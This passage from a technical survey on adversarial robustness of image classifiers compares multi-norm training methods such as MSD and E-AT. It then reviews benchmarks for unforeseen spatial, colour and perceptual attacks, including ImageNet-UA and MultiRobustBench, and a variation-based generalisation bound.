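The max and avg strategies run each attack separately, so the L1 attack cannot build on progress made by the L-infinity attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. Start with the unaltered picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
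3. Make three candidates by taking one L-infinity step, one L2 step and one L1 step from the current change.
4. Project each candidate onto the ball for its own norm.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and return to step 2. On CIFAR-10 they ran 50 rounds.

The network then trains on the final picture, as in ordinary adversarial training.

"Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models" trained PreAct ResNet-18 models with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. It tested them on 1,000 images with a broad set of attacks, most of them with ten random restarts. Its method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the three norms in a single attack during training. The MSD model classified 47.0% of the images correctly under every attack, compared with 40.6% for training on the average loss across the three norms, 34.9% for training on the worst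 of the three, and 15.6% for training against L-infinity alone. MSD seemed to sacrifice little accuracy elsewhere, scoring 48.0% under L-infinity attacks and 81.1% on clean images, against 50.7% and 83.3% for the L-infinity model.

When Croce and Hein tested the original MSD model with stronger attacks, its union accuracy fell to 41.4%. Their slightly larger L-infinity budget (8/255 instead of 0.03) may explain some of the drop, but L1 accuracy also fell, from 53.0% to 46.5%, even though the L1 budget was the same.

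Croce and Hein then retrained the network from scratch three times with each method and tested every version with the same attacks at the usual budgets. The table gives the averages in per cent and the training time in seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) on a single graphics processor.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | Union | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
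| L-infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 153 |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 195 |
| Random norm per batch (SAT) | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

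Max beats avg by 3.9 points here, but avg beat max by 5.7 points in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, who reduced the L2 training budget to 0.3 to get their best max and avg models. A difference of a few points between these methods may therefore come from tuning. The gap between all of them and the L-infinity model is at least 33 points of union accuracy, which is far too large to come from tuning.

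E-AT, or extreme norms adversarial training, is Croce and Hein's own method. It skips L2 attacks, since a linear classifier that withstands the L1 and L-infinity attacks at these budgets also withstands the L2 attack. Each batch uses only one attack, so an epoch takes about as long as in single-norm training. The probability of choosing L1 is

$$\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_\infty}$$

where r₁ and r∞ are the network's recent error rates under the two attacks. If a network is wrong on 92% of pictures under L1 and 52% under L-infinity, it trains on L1 attacks 64% of the time, and the share falls as its L1 errors become rarer.

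Leaving L2 attacks out of training did little harm. E-AT scored 66.4% under L2 without training on them, 2.3 points below the model trained only against L2 attacks. Max training rarely used L2 attacks anyway, because they almost never had the highest loss.

### The price at 8/255

Every multi-norm method in the table scores lower at 8/255 than L-infinity training does. Max loses 2.4 points, MSD 3.2, E-AT 5.1, avg 7.3 and SAT 7.4. The methods that lose more at 8/255 generally lose less clean accuracy. Max loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy, MSD 2.9, E-AT 2.1 and SAT 0.1, while avg gains 0.6. The choice of method therefore seems to give a trainer some control over which of the two scores drops more.

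Choosing among these eight networks by their accuracy at 8/255 would select the L-infinity model, which has the lowest union accuracy. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure in *MultiRobustBench* that exposes this problem. Their competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any model achieves under that attack. If the single-norm specialists in the table are taken as the best models, the max model's ratios are 95% for L-infinity, 96% for L2 and 82% for L1, while the L-infinity model's are 100%, 87% and 11%.

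### How cheaply a model can change norms

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned finished models, meaning that they continued training them briefly on different attacks. Three epochs of E-AT on the small network take about eight minutes, while training it from scratch for 80 epochs takes more than three hours. They applied the same short treatment to five L-infinity models from other groups. These are the results in per cent:

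| Model | L-infinity before | L-infinity after | L1 before | L1 after | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 50.9 | 46.0 | 5.0 | 49.2 | 43.4 |
| Gowal, no extra data | 56.6 | 49.3 | 8.5 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Carmon, extra data | 59.1 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 48.7 |
| Gowal, extra data | 62.9 | 53.9 | 10.8 | 56.9 | 50.1 |
| Gowal, extra data, largest network | 65.6 | 54.3 | 8.1 | 58.3 | 51.2 |

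The five models rank in the same order by accuracy at 8/255 before fine-tuning as by union accuracy afterwards. Their original L1 scores predicted the final order less well. This is modest evidence, since there are only five models and three come from one group, but it suggests that an 8/255 ranking may be more useful for choosing a model to fine-tune than for predicting a model's L1 accuracy without fine-tuning.

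The largest model's lead over Engstrom's shrank from 14.7 points at 8/255 to 7.8 points in union accuracy. The change also lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 11.3 points, compared with 4.9 for Engstrom's.

Fine-tuning for a single other norm improves robustness under that norm even more, but lowers it further at 8/255. Three epochs of L1 training raised the largest model from 8.1% to 70.2% under L1, where the previous record, set by a much smaller network, was 60.3%. Its score at 8/255 fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Three epochs of L2 training brought it to 80.0% under L2, close to the 81.7% of a network of the same design that Gowal's group had trained for L2. Fine-tuning that L2 network for L-infinity was less successful. It reached only 58.5% at 8/255, 7 points below the L-infinity original.

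After one epoch of L-infinity training, Engstrom's L2 model for ImageNet reached 31.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, slightly above the 29.8% of a model with the same architecture that had trained for L-infinity throughout. The fine-tuned model still had 40.1% robust accuracy against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 17.7% for the L-infinity model.

These quick conversions depend on starting from a robust model. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an undefended PreAct ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs, its clean accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 66.6% and its union accuracy reached only 29.8%. The same network trained first for L-infinity robustness kept 82.3% clean accuracy and reached 41.2% union accuracy. Starting from L2 or L1 training gave union accuracies of 39.1% and 40.1%, so most of the benefit comes from robust training in general rather than from the choice of L-infinity at 8/255.

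After 15 epochs of fine-tuning, the model initially trained against L-infinity attacks reached 43.2% union accuracy and 84.6% clean accuracy, both slightly better than E-AT from scratch. Features learned at 8/255 evidently remain useful for other norms even when the network's predictions are not yet robust in those norms. But the model's owner has to know which attacks to prepare for, and the model has almost no L1 robustness before fine-tuning.

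### Multi-norm results since 2025

Newer papers report further progress, though they do not all measure the same thing. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP, Jiang and Singh's multi-norm training framework, with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. *S2O* reports the best union accuracy so far for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first is 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and the second is 8/255, 1.5 and 12 for the same norms.

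The L-infinity test in that first set is redundant because the L2 ball of 0.5 contains every L-infinity change of up to 2.3 steps, so the union accuracy measures robustness to only two of the three attacks. With budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1.5 for L2, neither ball contains the other, and all three attacks affect the union accuracy.

*Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with avg, MSD, E-AT and RAMP but defines "union" as the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies under AutoAttack. By that definition, the L-infinity model in Croce and Hein's comparison would score about 54% and the max model about 56%, whereas their worst-case union accuracies over three norms are 6.3% and 44.0%. A reader who mistook the average for worst-case accuracy would conclude that multi-norm training hardly matters.

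*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses the worst-case definition. Its network sends each picture to a suitable mixture of sub-networks, so it changes the architecture as well as the training. It reports a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8%. On both datasets, it also has the highest accuracy under each of the three norms separately. Part of the conflict between norms may therefore come from using one set of weights for all three.

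Adding more kinds of attack to training can make it harder to balance robustness across them. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts with an L-infinity model for CIFAR-10 and measures how training it against one of 21 attacks affects its robustness to the others. Training against Lp attacks helped with most "semantic" attacks, which change properties such as colour or orientation, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. In this experiment, the total losses slightly outweighed the gains.

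### Training at larger budgets

Training a network at 8/255 does not directly prepare it for changes of 12/255 or 16/255. Standard adversarial training works poorly when the budget is simply raised to 16/255, both because good weights are harder to find and because the original label may no longer fit the changed image.

Early in training, a network has learned only weak patterns, and an attacker with a large budget can reverse all of them. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. A partly trained network can have a higher loss than that under attack, so training may settle on nearly equal probabilities for every class.

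On MNIST, Croce and Hein found that raising the training budgets from 0.3 to 0.33 for L-infinity and from 10 to 14 for L1 made union accuracy worse when they trained from scratch. When they instead used the larger budgets to fine-tune a network that was already robust under L2, it averaged 56.2% union accuracy after five epochs, compared with 50.6% for E-AT from scratch at the normal budgets. They suspected that the larger budgets made the task too hard to learn from the beginning, and cited earlier work that found the same problem with a single norm. Tramèr and Boneh, also working on MNIST, used only a third of the budget during the first epoch to help training converge faster.

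A gradual start does not solve the labelling problem. Adversarial training gives every altered picture its original label, so if a larger ball includes pictures of another class, the network learns the wrong label for them. Training with a larger ball may also make the network ignore faint but genuine features, since the attacker can now erase them.

In 2022, Addepalli and colleagues changed the training target to account for such label changes. Their CIFAR-10 model does better than Engstrom's on the whole-curve index, as one would hope from training for larger perturbations, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the new target may not explain the whole lead.

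Ordinary robust accuracy is also a poor measure for this kind of method, because it counts a changed answer as wrong even when the object has changed and the new answer is right.

### When a method transfers but a model does not

A method developed at 8/255 can be useful under another norm even if the model trained with it at 8/255 is not. Someone who needs L2 robustness can take the larger network, the extra data or the new loss and train with L2 attacks instead. Testing the original L-infinity model under L2 does not show whether the method works with L2 training.

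Besides the PreAct ResNet-18, Croce and Hein trained a much larger WideResNet-28-10 under each norm. They also changed the training schedule and used a version of the TRADES loss for the larger network, so any gain over the smaller network can't be attributed to size alone. The scores are in per cent.

| Trained under | Tested under | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
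| L-infinity | L-infinity | 48.1 | 52.0 | 3.9 |
| L2 | L2 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 2.2 |
| L1 | L1 | 59.5 | 61.6 | 2.1 |
| All three (max) | Union | 44.0 | 47.4 | 3.4 |
| L-infinity | L2 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | L1 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 2.8 |

The package helped under every norm when the network was trained for that norm. It did not improve the L-infinity model under L2, so testing only that model would have wrongly suggested that the package doesn't help with L2. Under L1, the L-infinity model gained 2.8 points but remained more than 50 points below the model trained for L1.

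The models from Gowal's group show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Their largest L-infinity network, trained with extra photographs, beats Engstrom's by 14.7 points at 8/255 and by 7.5 points under L2. The same design trained for L2 beats Engstrom's L2 model by 11.4 points. Larger networks and more data thus seem to help under both norms, although these models also differ in other ways. Croce and Hein left out models trained on synthetic images, so their comparison doesn't show whether the gains from synthetic images carry over too.

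*S2O* offers some evidence that changes to the loss can help across norms. Its penalty on the weights is a general addition to adversarial training, and it also improved RAMP's multi-norm results. However, Dai and colleagues found in their benchmark of 16 defences that general trends in robustness to a single attack do not necessarily hold for robustness to many attacks.

A method can also fail under a new norm because one of its parts no longer works. When Maini and colleagues trained a network with their L1 version of PGD, it scored 69.1% against that attack but only 8.4% against the Pointwise Attack, which does not use gradients. Croce and Hein trained the same architecture with a better L1 attack and reached 59.5% under L1. Adversarial training therefore transfers to L1, but only with an attack that searches the L1 ball well.

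Testing a new training method under other norms need not take much computing time. Training a PreAct ResNet-18 once under L2 and once under L1 takes just under eight hours on one graphics processor, at the speeds in Croce and Hein's comparison.

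## Tests with spatial, colour, perceptual and unforeseen perturbations

The attacks so far add a perturbation to the pixel values, and a norm limits its size. An attacker can also bend a picture, recolour it or cover it with snow. Many of these changes, such as a one-pixel shift, lie far outside the usual norm balls, so only experiments can show whether training at 8/255 helps against them.

### How testers limit these changes

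An attacker who rotates and shifts a whole picture chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, and the tester caps each of them. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues searched by brute force for combinations that cause errors. In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues used PGD to find a matrix that rotates, shifts, scales and shears the picture. They left this attack out of their ranking because it was much weaker than attacks that move each pixel separately.

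StAdv, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an attack of that stronger kind. It gives every pixel its own small displacement, so on a CIFAR-10 picture the attacker controls 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 numbers. The attack looks for the field of displacements f that minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,f)+\tau\,\ell_{\mathrm{flow}}(f)$$

The first term is low when the network misclassifies the bent picture. The second grows when neighbouring pixels move in different directions, so keeping it low stops the picture from breaking up. Dai and colleagues ran StAdv at 20 strengths ε up to 0.1 and set τ to 0.0025/ε, so a stronger attack is also penalised less for bending the picture unevenly. The elastic attack is a variant that caps every displacement and then blurs the displacement field to smooth it.

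ReColorAdv, by Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), leaves the pixels in place and uses a function to map old colours to new ones. It has its own strength parameter, ε, and a penalty makes neighbouring pixels change colour in similar ways.

Testers can also limit the LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures, which measures how far apart their internal features are in a trained network such as AlexNet. This distance agrees with human judgement better than Lp norms do. The PPGD attack works like ordinary PGD but projects the altered picture back to within the permitted LPIPS distance. The LPA attack is stronger and replaces the hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it.

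### Models trained at 8/255

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) trained several networks at 8/255 and tested them against StAdv, ReColorAdv and larger budgets. In the table below, each column after "8/255" gives the percentage of pictures that the network classifies correctly under both the training attack and the named one. The last column gives the percentage it classifies correctly under every attack.

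| Dataset and network | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | L2 1 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 79.7 | 44.4 | 26.1 | 30.8 | 7.3 | 44.4 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.9 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 4.0 | 22.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 49.6 | 25.7 |

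On CIFAR-10, StAdv fools an 8/255-trained model on nearly every image that the model still classifies correctly under the 8/255 attack, while ReColorAdv fools it on none of them. "Unforeseen" attacks therefore include some that 8/255 training defends against completely and others that it barely resists. ReColorAdv may fail because most of the colour changes it permits fit inside the L-infinity ball, in which case the test adds little.

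Among the three CIFAR-10 networks, WRN-28-10 scores highest at 8/255 and VGG-16 lowest, but the order reverses under L2, StAdv and the full set. Choosing the network with the best 8/255 score would therefore mean choosing the worst one for the full set. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and the StAdv differences are only a few points.

On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, about two thirds of the surviving pictures also withstand StAdv. Dai and colleagues used the original StAdv settings throughout, so the attack's strength relative to the pictures may differ between datasets. The near-total failure on CIFAR-10 can't be taken as a general fact about spatial attacks.

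### Perceptual adversarial training

In 2021 Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training on LPIPS attacks, hoping that one measure closer to human perception would cover many kinds of perturbation at once. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), is ordinary adversarial training that uses a fast approximation of LPA as the attack, limited to a chosen LPIPS distance.

Their CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-50 trained with a distance of 1, kept 64.5% accuracy under StAdv and 67.5% under ReColorAdv. It scored 28.7% at 8/255 and 33.3% under L2 with a budget of 1, and it classified 27.8% of the pictures correctly under all four attacks. The share it classified correctly under both StAdv and 8/255 must therefore lie between 27.8% and 28.7%, compared with 4.4% for the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. The networks differ, and details of the tests may too, but the gap is too large for either difference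 to explain.

PAT's clean accuracy, though, was only 71.6%, about 11 points below the ResNet-18's, and its accuracy at 8/255 was almost 19 points lower. When Dai and colleagues tested PAT at a training distance of 0.5, accuracy was 86.6% on clean images and 38.8% at 8/255, but only 5.8% under StAdv. Of these two PAT models, the one with the higher 8/255 score again had almost no spatial robustness.

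StAdv was also less unforeseen for PAT than it looks. Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS threat model, which PAT trains on, is the strongest of those that Laidlaw's group tested and contains a large portion of the others. Even within that threat model, PAT was still far from robust. The model trained at an LPIPS distance of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy against LPA at half that distance.

### ImageNet-UA and the calibration of strength

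Comparing attacks as different as blurring and snowfall requires choosing a strength for each, and that choice can change the result. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that an L2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warping at small distortions but failed at large ones, so a test at a single badly chosen strength could have supported either conclusion.

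The first version of their suite, ImageNet-UA, has six test attacks: L1, elastic, fog, snow, striped "Gabor" noise and JPEG. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that describe wave patterns in small blocks of a compressed picture, then converts them back into pixels. In the fog and snow attacks, the attacker adjusts the weather instead of drawing it at random. The adjusted snowflakes are fainter than random ones but cause more errors.

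Kang and colleagues set the strengths by how well adversarial training copes with each attack:

1. They trained networks directly against an attack at many strengths. The best accuracy that any of them reached at a given test strength is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
2. The weakest permitted strength is the largest one at which such a specialist does nearly as well as an ordinary network does on unaltered pictures.
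3. The strongest is the point at which the specialist's accuracy drops below 25%, or the pictures start to confuse people.
4. Within that range they picked six strengths whose ATA values came closest to those of the L-infinity attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps.

A model M then gets a score for attack A, called UAR:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

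A score of 100 means that M does as well overall as the specialists, and mUAR is the mean score over the six attacks. The strengths aren't perfectly matched across attacks. At the top strength, the L-infinity specialist keeps 12.9% accuracy and the JPEG specialist 1.1%, but the fog specialist keeps 64.7%.

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes under L-infinity, drawing the budget for each attack at random between zero and a maximum. The results by maximum budget, in steps of 1/255, were:

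| Maximum training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR, L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L-infinity training helps against attacks not used in training. mUAR triples between no adversarial training and a budget of 4, and more than half of that gain comes from the first increase in budget. Going from 4 to 8 adds 10.5 points under L-infinity but nothing against other attacks. Raising the budget to 16 lowers mUAR by almost 5 points, while the L-infinity score keeps rising. Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks had begun to fit L-infinity changes at the expense of other kinds.

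Lost clean accuracy does not seem to explain the decline. It does make a network fail more often at weak attack strengths, but the most heavily L2-trained network had even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, and scored 50.5. The best L2-trained network reached 50.7, with an L-infinity score of 79.6, close to that of the network trained at a budget of 8. Training on both norms together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised mUAR only to 50.9. The specialists against individual attacks all scored above 80.

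### The enlarged suite

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, rebuilt the suite in a much later version of the same paper, also listed in September 2023 as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The new version has nineteen attacks outside the Lp norms, eighteen of them new. In each attack, a function A turns the picture x and a set of hidden numbers δ into an altered picture, and PGD searches over δ within a norm limit:

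$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The norm here limits the settings of the distortion, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and not the change to the pixels. Eight core attacks determine the main score, UA2, which is simply the average accuracy against them at a medium strength. They keep JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor, drop L1 and fog, and add wood-grain rings, shifted colour bands, coloured polygons and coarse pixelation. These are some of the results on full ImageNet, in per cent:

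| Model | Clean | L-infinity 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 budget of 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

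For the ResNet-50, training at 8/255 raised UA2 by 8.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 21.6 points. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of pictures without labels, has the highest UA2 in the table and had no adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores almost twice as high as the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, although it misclassifies every picture under the 4/255 attack. A model can therefore score comparatively well on this suite without high L-infinity robustness, though even the best model fails on more than 70% of the attacked pictures.

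Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, which agrees with the earlier suite, but their scores for single attacks give some reason for caution. Against the JPEG attack, the L2-trained ResNet-50 scores 39.7% and the L-infinity one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%, so the L2 model's whole advantage comes from JPEG. L-infinity training can also work against JPEG, since the ConvNeXt and ViT models trained at 4/255 score 39.0% and 52.6% against it.

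Other results make the L2 advantage look less dependable. On CIFAR-10, L2 training at a budget of 1 gave a UA2 of 45.8% and L-infinity training at 8/255 gave 41.5%. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained at half these budgets on a synthetic dataset 1,000 times larger, L2 training scored 51.2% and L-infinity training 51.5%. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports average CIFAR-10 accuracies against unseen attacks of 44.8% and 43.0% for two L-infinity methods, TRADES and MART. In the same comparison, one L2-trained model did worse than both, averaging 36.1%, and another did better, averaging 48.6%.

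The peak at a budget of 4 also doesn't appear with the enlarged suite. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 had UA2 scores of 6.4%, 7.9% and 10.0%, so the score was still rising at the largest budget. The attacks, strengths, classes and training details all changed between the versions, so it isn't clear which change moved the peak. The safer reading of the older result is that robustness to attacks outside L-infinity can stop improving long before L-infinity robustness does, at a point that depends on the suite.

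Some additions to adversarial training helped more than a larger budget. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, going from 4/255 to 8/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 41.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Adding PixMix, which alters training images without any attack, when training at 4/255 raised UA2 to 45.1% and improved clean accuracy by 2.1 points. PixMix alone reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, so most of the robustness still came from adversarial training.

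Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a method that learns to generate noise for training against several norms. They reported that it scored 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best single-norm network. But their own L2-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% in another comparison, and the gain over that score is about 5 points.

### MultiRobustBench: a better average and a very bad worst case

MultiRobustBench returns to CIFAR-10 and tests at many more strengths. Dai and colleagues ran 16 published models against nine attack types (L1, L2, L-infinity, StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic, two JPEG attacks and LPIPS) at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. They also tested the models on unaltered pictures as a 181st setting.

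To score a model h, they took either the average or the minimum of its competitiveness ratio over all the settings P:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}}(h)=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here acc* is the best achievable accuracy. Nobody knows that value, so Dai and colleagues used the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained on that attack. A larger network could therefore score above 100.

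A network trained on all three norms with extra data had the best average ratio, 67.76. An L2-trained network by Rebuffi's group, which also used additional synthetic images, was second at 65.44. The same group's L-infinity network, from a method that led RobustBench at the time, came seventh, behind a defence that used no attacks in training and only penalised sensitivity to random changes. But Rebuffi's L-infinity network had the best average score of all 16 networks against the elastic attack, at 38.48.

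The best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since acc* can't exceed 100%, every model tested must have an accuracy of 3.3% or less in some setting, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A program that labels every picture "cat" would score 10% in every setting, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10, three times that of the best model. Dai and colleagues found that networks started training by guessing, and that their worst-case ratio fell quickly as they learned to classify.

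The average and the worst case can diverge like this because, in the average, a good score against a weak attack offsets a zero against a strong one. Adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average ratio with both L-infinity training at 8/255 and L2 training. The worst case stayed about the same with L-infinity training and fell with L2 training.

Worst-case accuracy also depends on the range of attack strengths. The L-infinity attacks go up to 0.1 (about 25/255), and 14 of the 20 exceed 8/255. The L2 attacks go up to 2.5, five times the usual budget. Adding stronger attacks to a suite can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it, and a suite that stopped at the usual budgets might not have pushed any model below chance.

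Dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for part of this. If an attack is so strong that no model can resist it, acc* is low too, and the ratio need not be low. A ratio of 3.3 means that the specialist was 30 times as accurate in the same setting, but the specialist's own accuracy may still be low. A specialist that always predicted the same class would score 10%, and a model with 0.3% accuracy would then have a ratio of 3. The conclusion that every model has a severe weakness somewhere in the suite is sound, but that weakness may be at an attack strength that doesn't matter.

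### A bound on the loss under unforeseen attacks

Why does robustness carry over to some unseen attacks and not to others? In their 2022 paper, Dai and colleagues derived a condition under which it should. They call the set of changes used in training the source S and the attacker's larger set the target T, which contains all of S. They also split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final stage g, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over a set of changes N is

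$$\mathcal V(h,N)=\mathbb E\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

For each picture, variation measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two permitted copies. The bound is then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T)$$

where L is the average worst-case loss, and ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final stage can change with their inputs. The argument is short. Take the most harmful copy of a picture in T and the most harmful one in S. Both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the largest distance that V averages. The final stage can stretch that distance by a factor of σ at most, and the loss by a further factor of ρ. Averaging over pictures gives the bound.

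A trainer who doesn't know T can't compute the variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function s such that V(h,T) never exceeds s(V(h,S)). Reducing variation over the known attack S then also limits it over the unknown attack T. They proved that such a function exists for linear feature extractors when T adds another Lp ball to S, provided that the extractor isn't vastly more sensitive to some directions than to others. Otherwise, its output could change very little under every perturbation in S but a lot under one in T.

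The evidence for neural networks is a plot of source and target variation for 315 saved networks per source norm. The points lie below a straight line with a fairly small slope. However, the 315 networks are snapshots from 15 training runs, so they are far from independent, and the plotted targets are L-infinity and L2 attacks, not spatial ones.

The training method that follows from this adds the variation to the usual adversarial loss, with a weight λ:

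$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The second attack looks for two permitted copies of the same picture that the network treats as differently as possible. TRADES also penalises changes in the output, but it compares an altered picture with the original. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, with the same "All" column as before:

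| Network | λ | Clean | 8/255 | 8/255 and StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 79.7 | 44.4 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 10.6 | 6.8 |

Variation regularization lowers the clean accuracy of the WRN-28-10 network by 13 points and that of the ResNet-18 by about 10. Dai and colleagues suspect that it makes the boundary between classes too smooth for the network to fit some pictures. The penalty also slows training.

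The two WRN-28-10 networks have nearly the same accuracy at 8/255, 49.86% and 49.94%, but the one without the penalty withstands the full set of attacks on only 1.1% of pictures, compared with 14.7% for the one with it. Someone comparing only clean accuracy and the 8/255 score would choose the network without the penalty, because its clean accuracy is much higher. The penalty doesn't help in every case. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell slightly with the penalty, from 24.9% to 24.4%.

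The penalty did much less harm when combined with PAT at an LPIPS distance of 0.5. Accuracy against StAdv rose from 5.8% to 44.9%, and the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, though accuracy at 8/255 dropped from 38.8% to 31.4%. At a distance of 1, where PAT was already strong, the penalty raised accuracy under all four attacks by only one point.

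These gains don't confirm the bound itself, which Dai and colleagues say can be quite loose and a poor predictor of the loss under unforeseen attacks. The bound also applies to loss rather than accuracy. In most of the experiments, they treated the whole network as the feature extractor. Such a network can halve its variation by halving all its outputs, without changing any of its predictions. The ordinary loss discourages this scaling, but because it is possible, low variation alone doesn't show that a network is robust.

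### When a correlation is not transfer

Kaufmann and colleagues found that Lp robustness and UA2 are correlated across models. This could be because L-infinity robustness carries over to other attacks, or because something else, such as a better network or more data, improves both scores.

The four adversarially trained models in the ImageNet-UA table show how this can happen. The correlation between their L-infinity and UA2 scores is 0.90, but it comes from the gap between the two ResNet-50 networks and the two newer designs. Within each of these pairs, clean accuracy is about the same, and the model with the higher L-infinity score has the lower UA2 score. Four models are too few to support a conclusion about the field, and the order within each pair could just as well have been the reverse. But they show that the two scores can be highly correlated even when choosing the model with the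 higher L-infinity score, among otherwise similar models, doesn't improve UA2.

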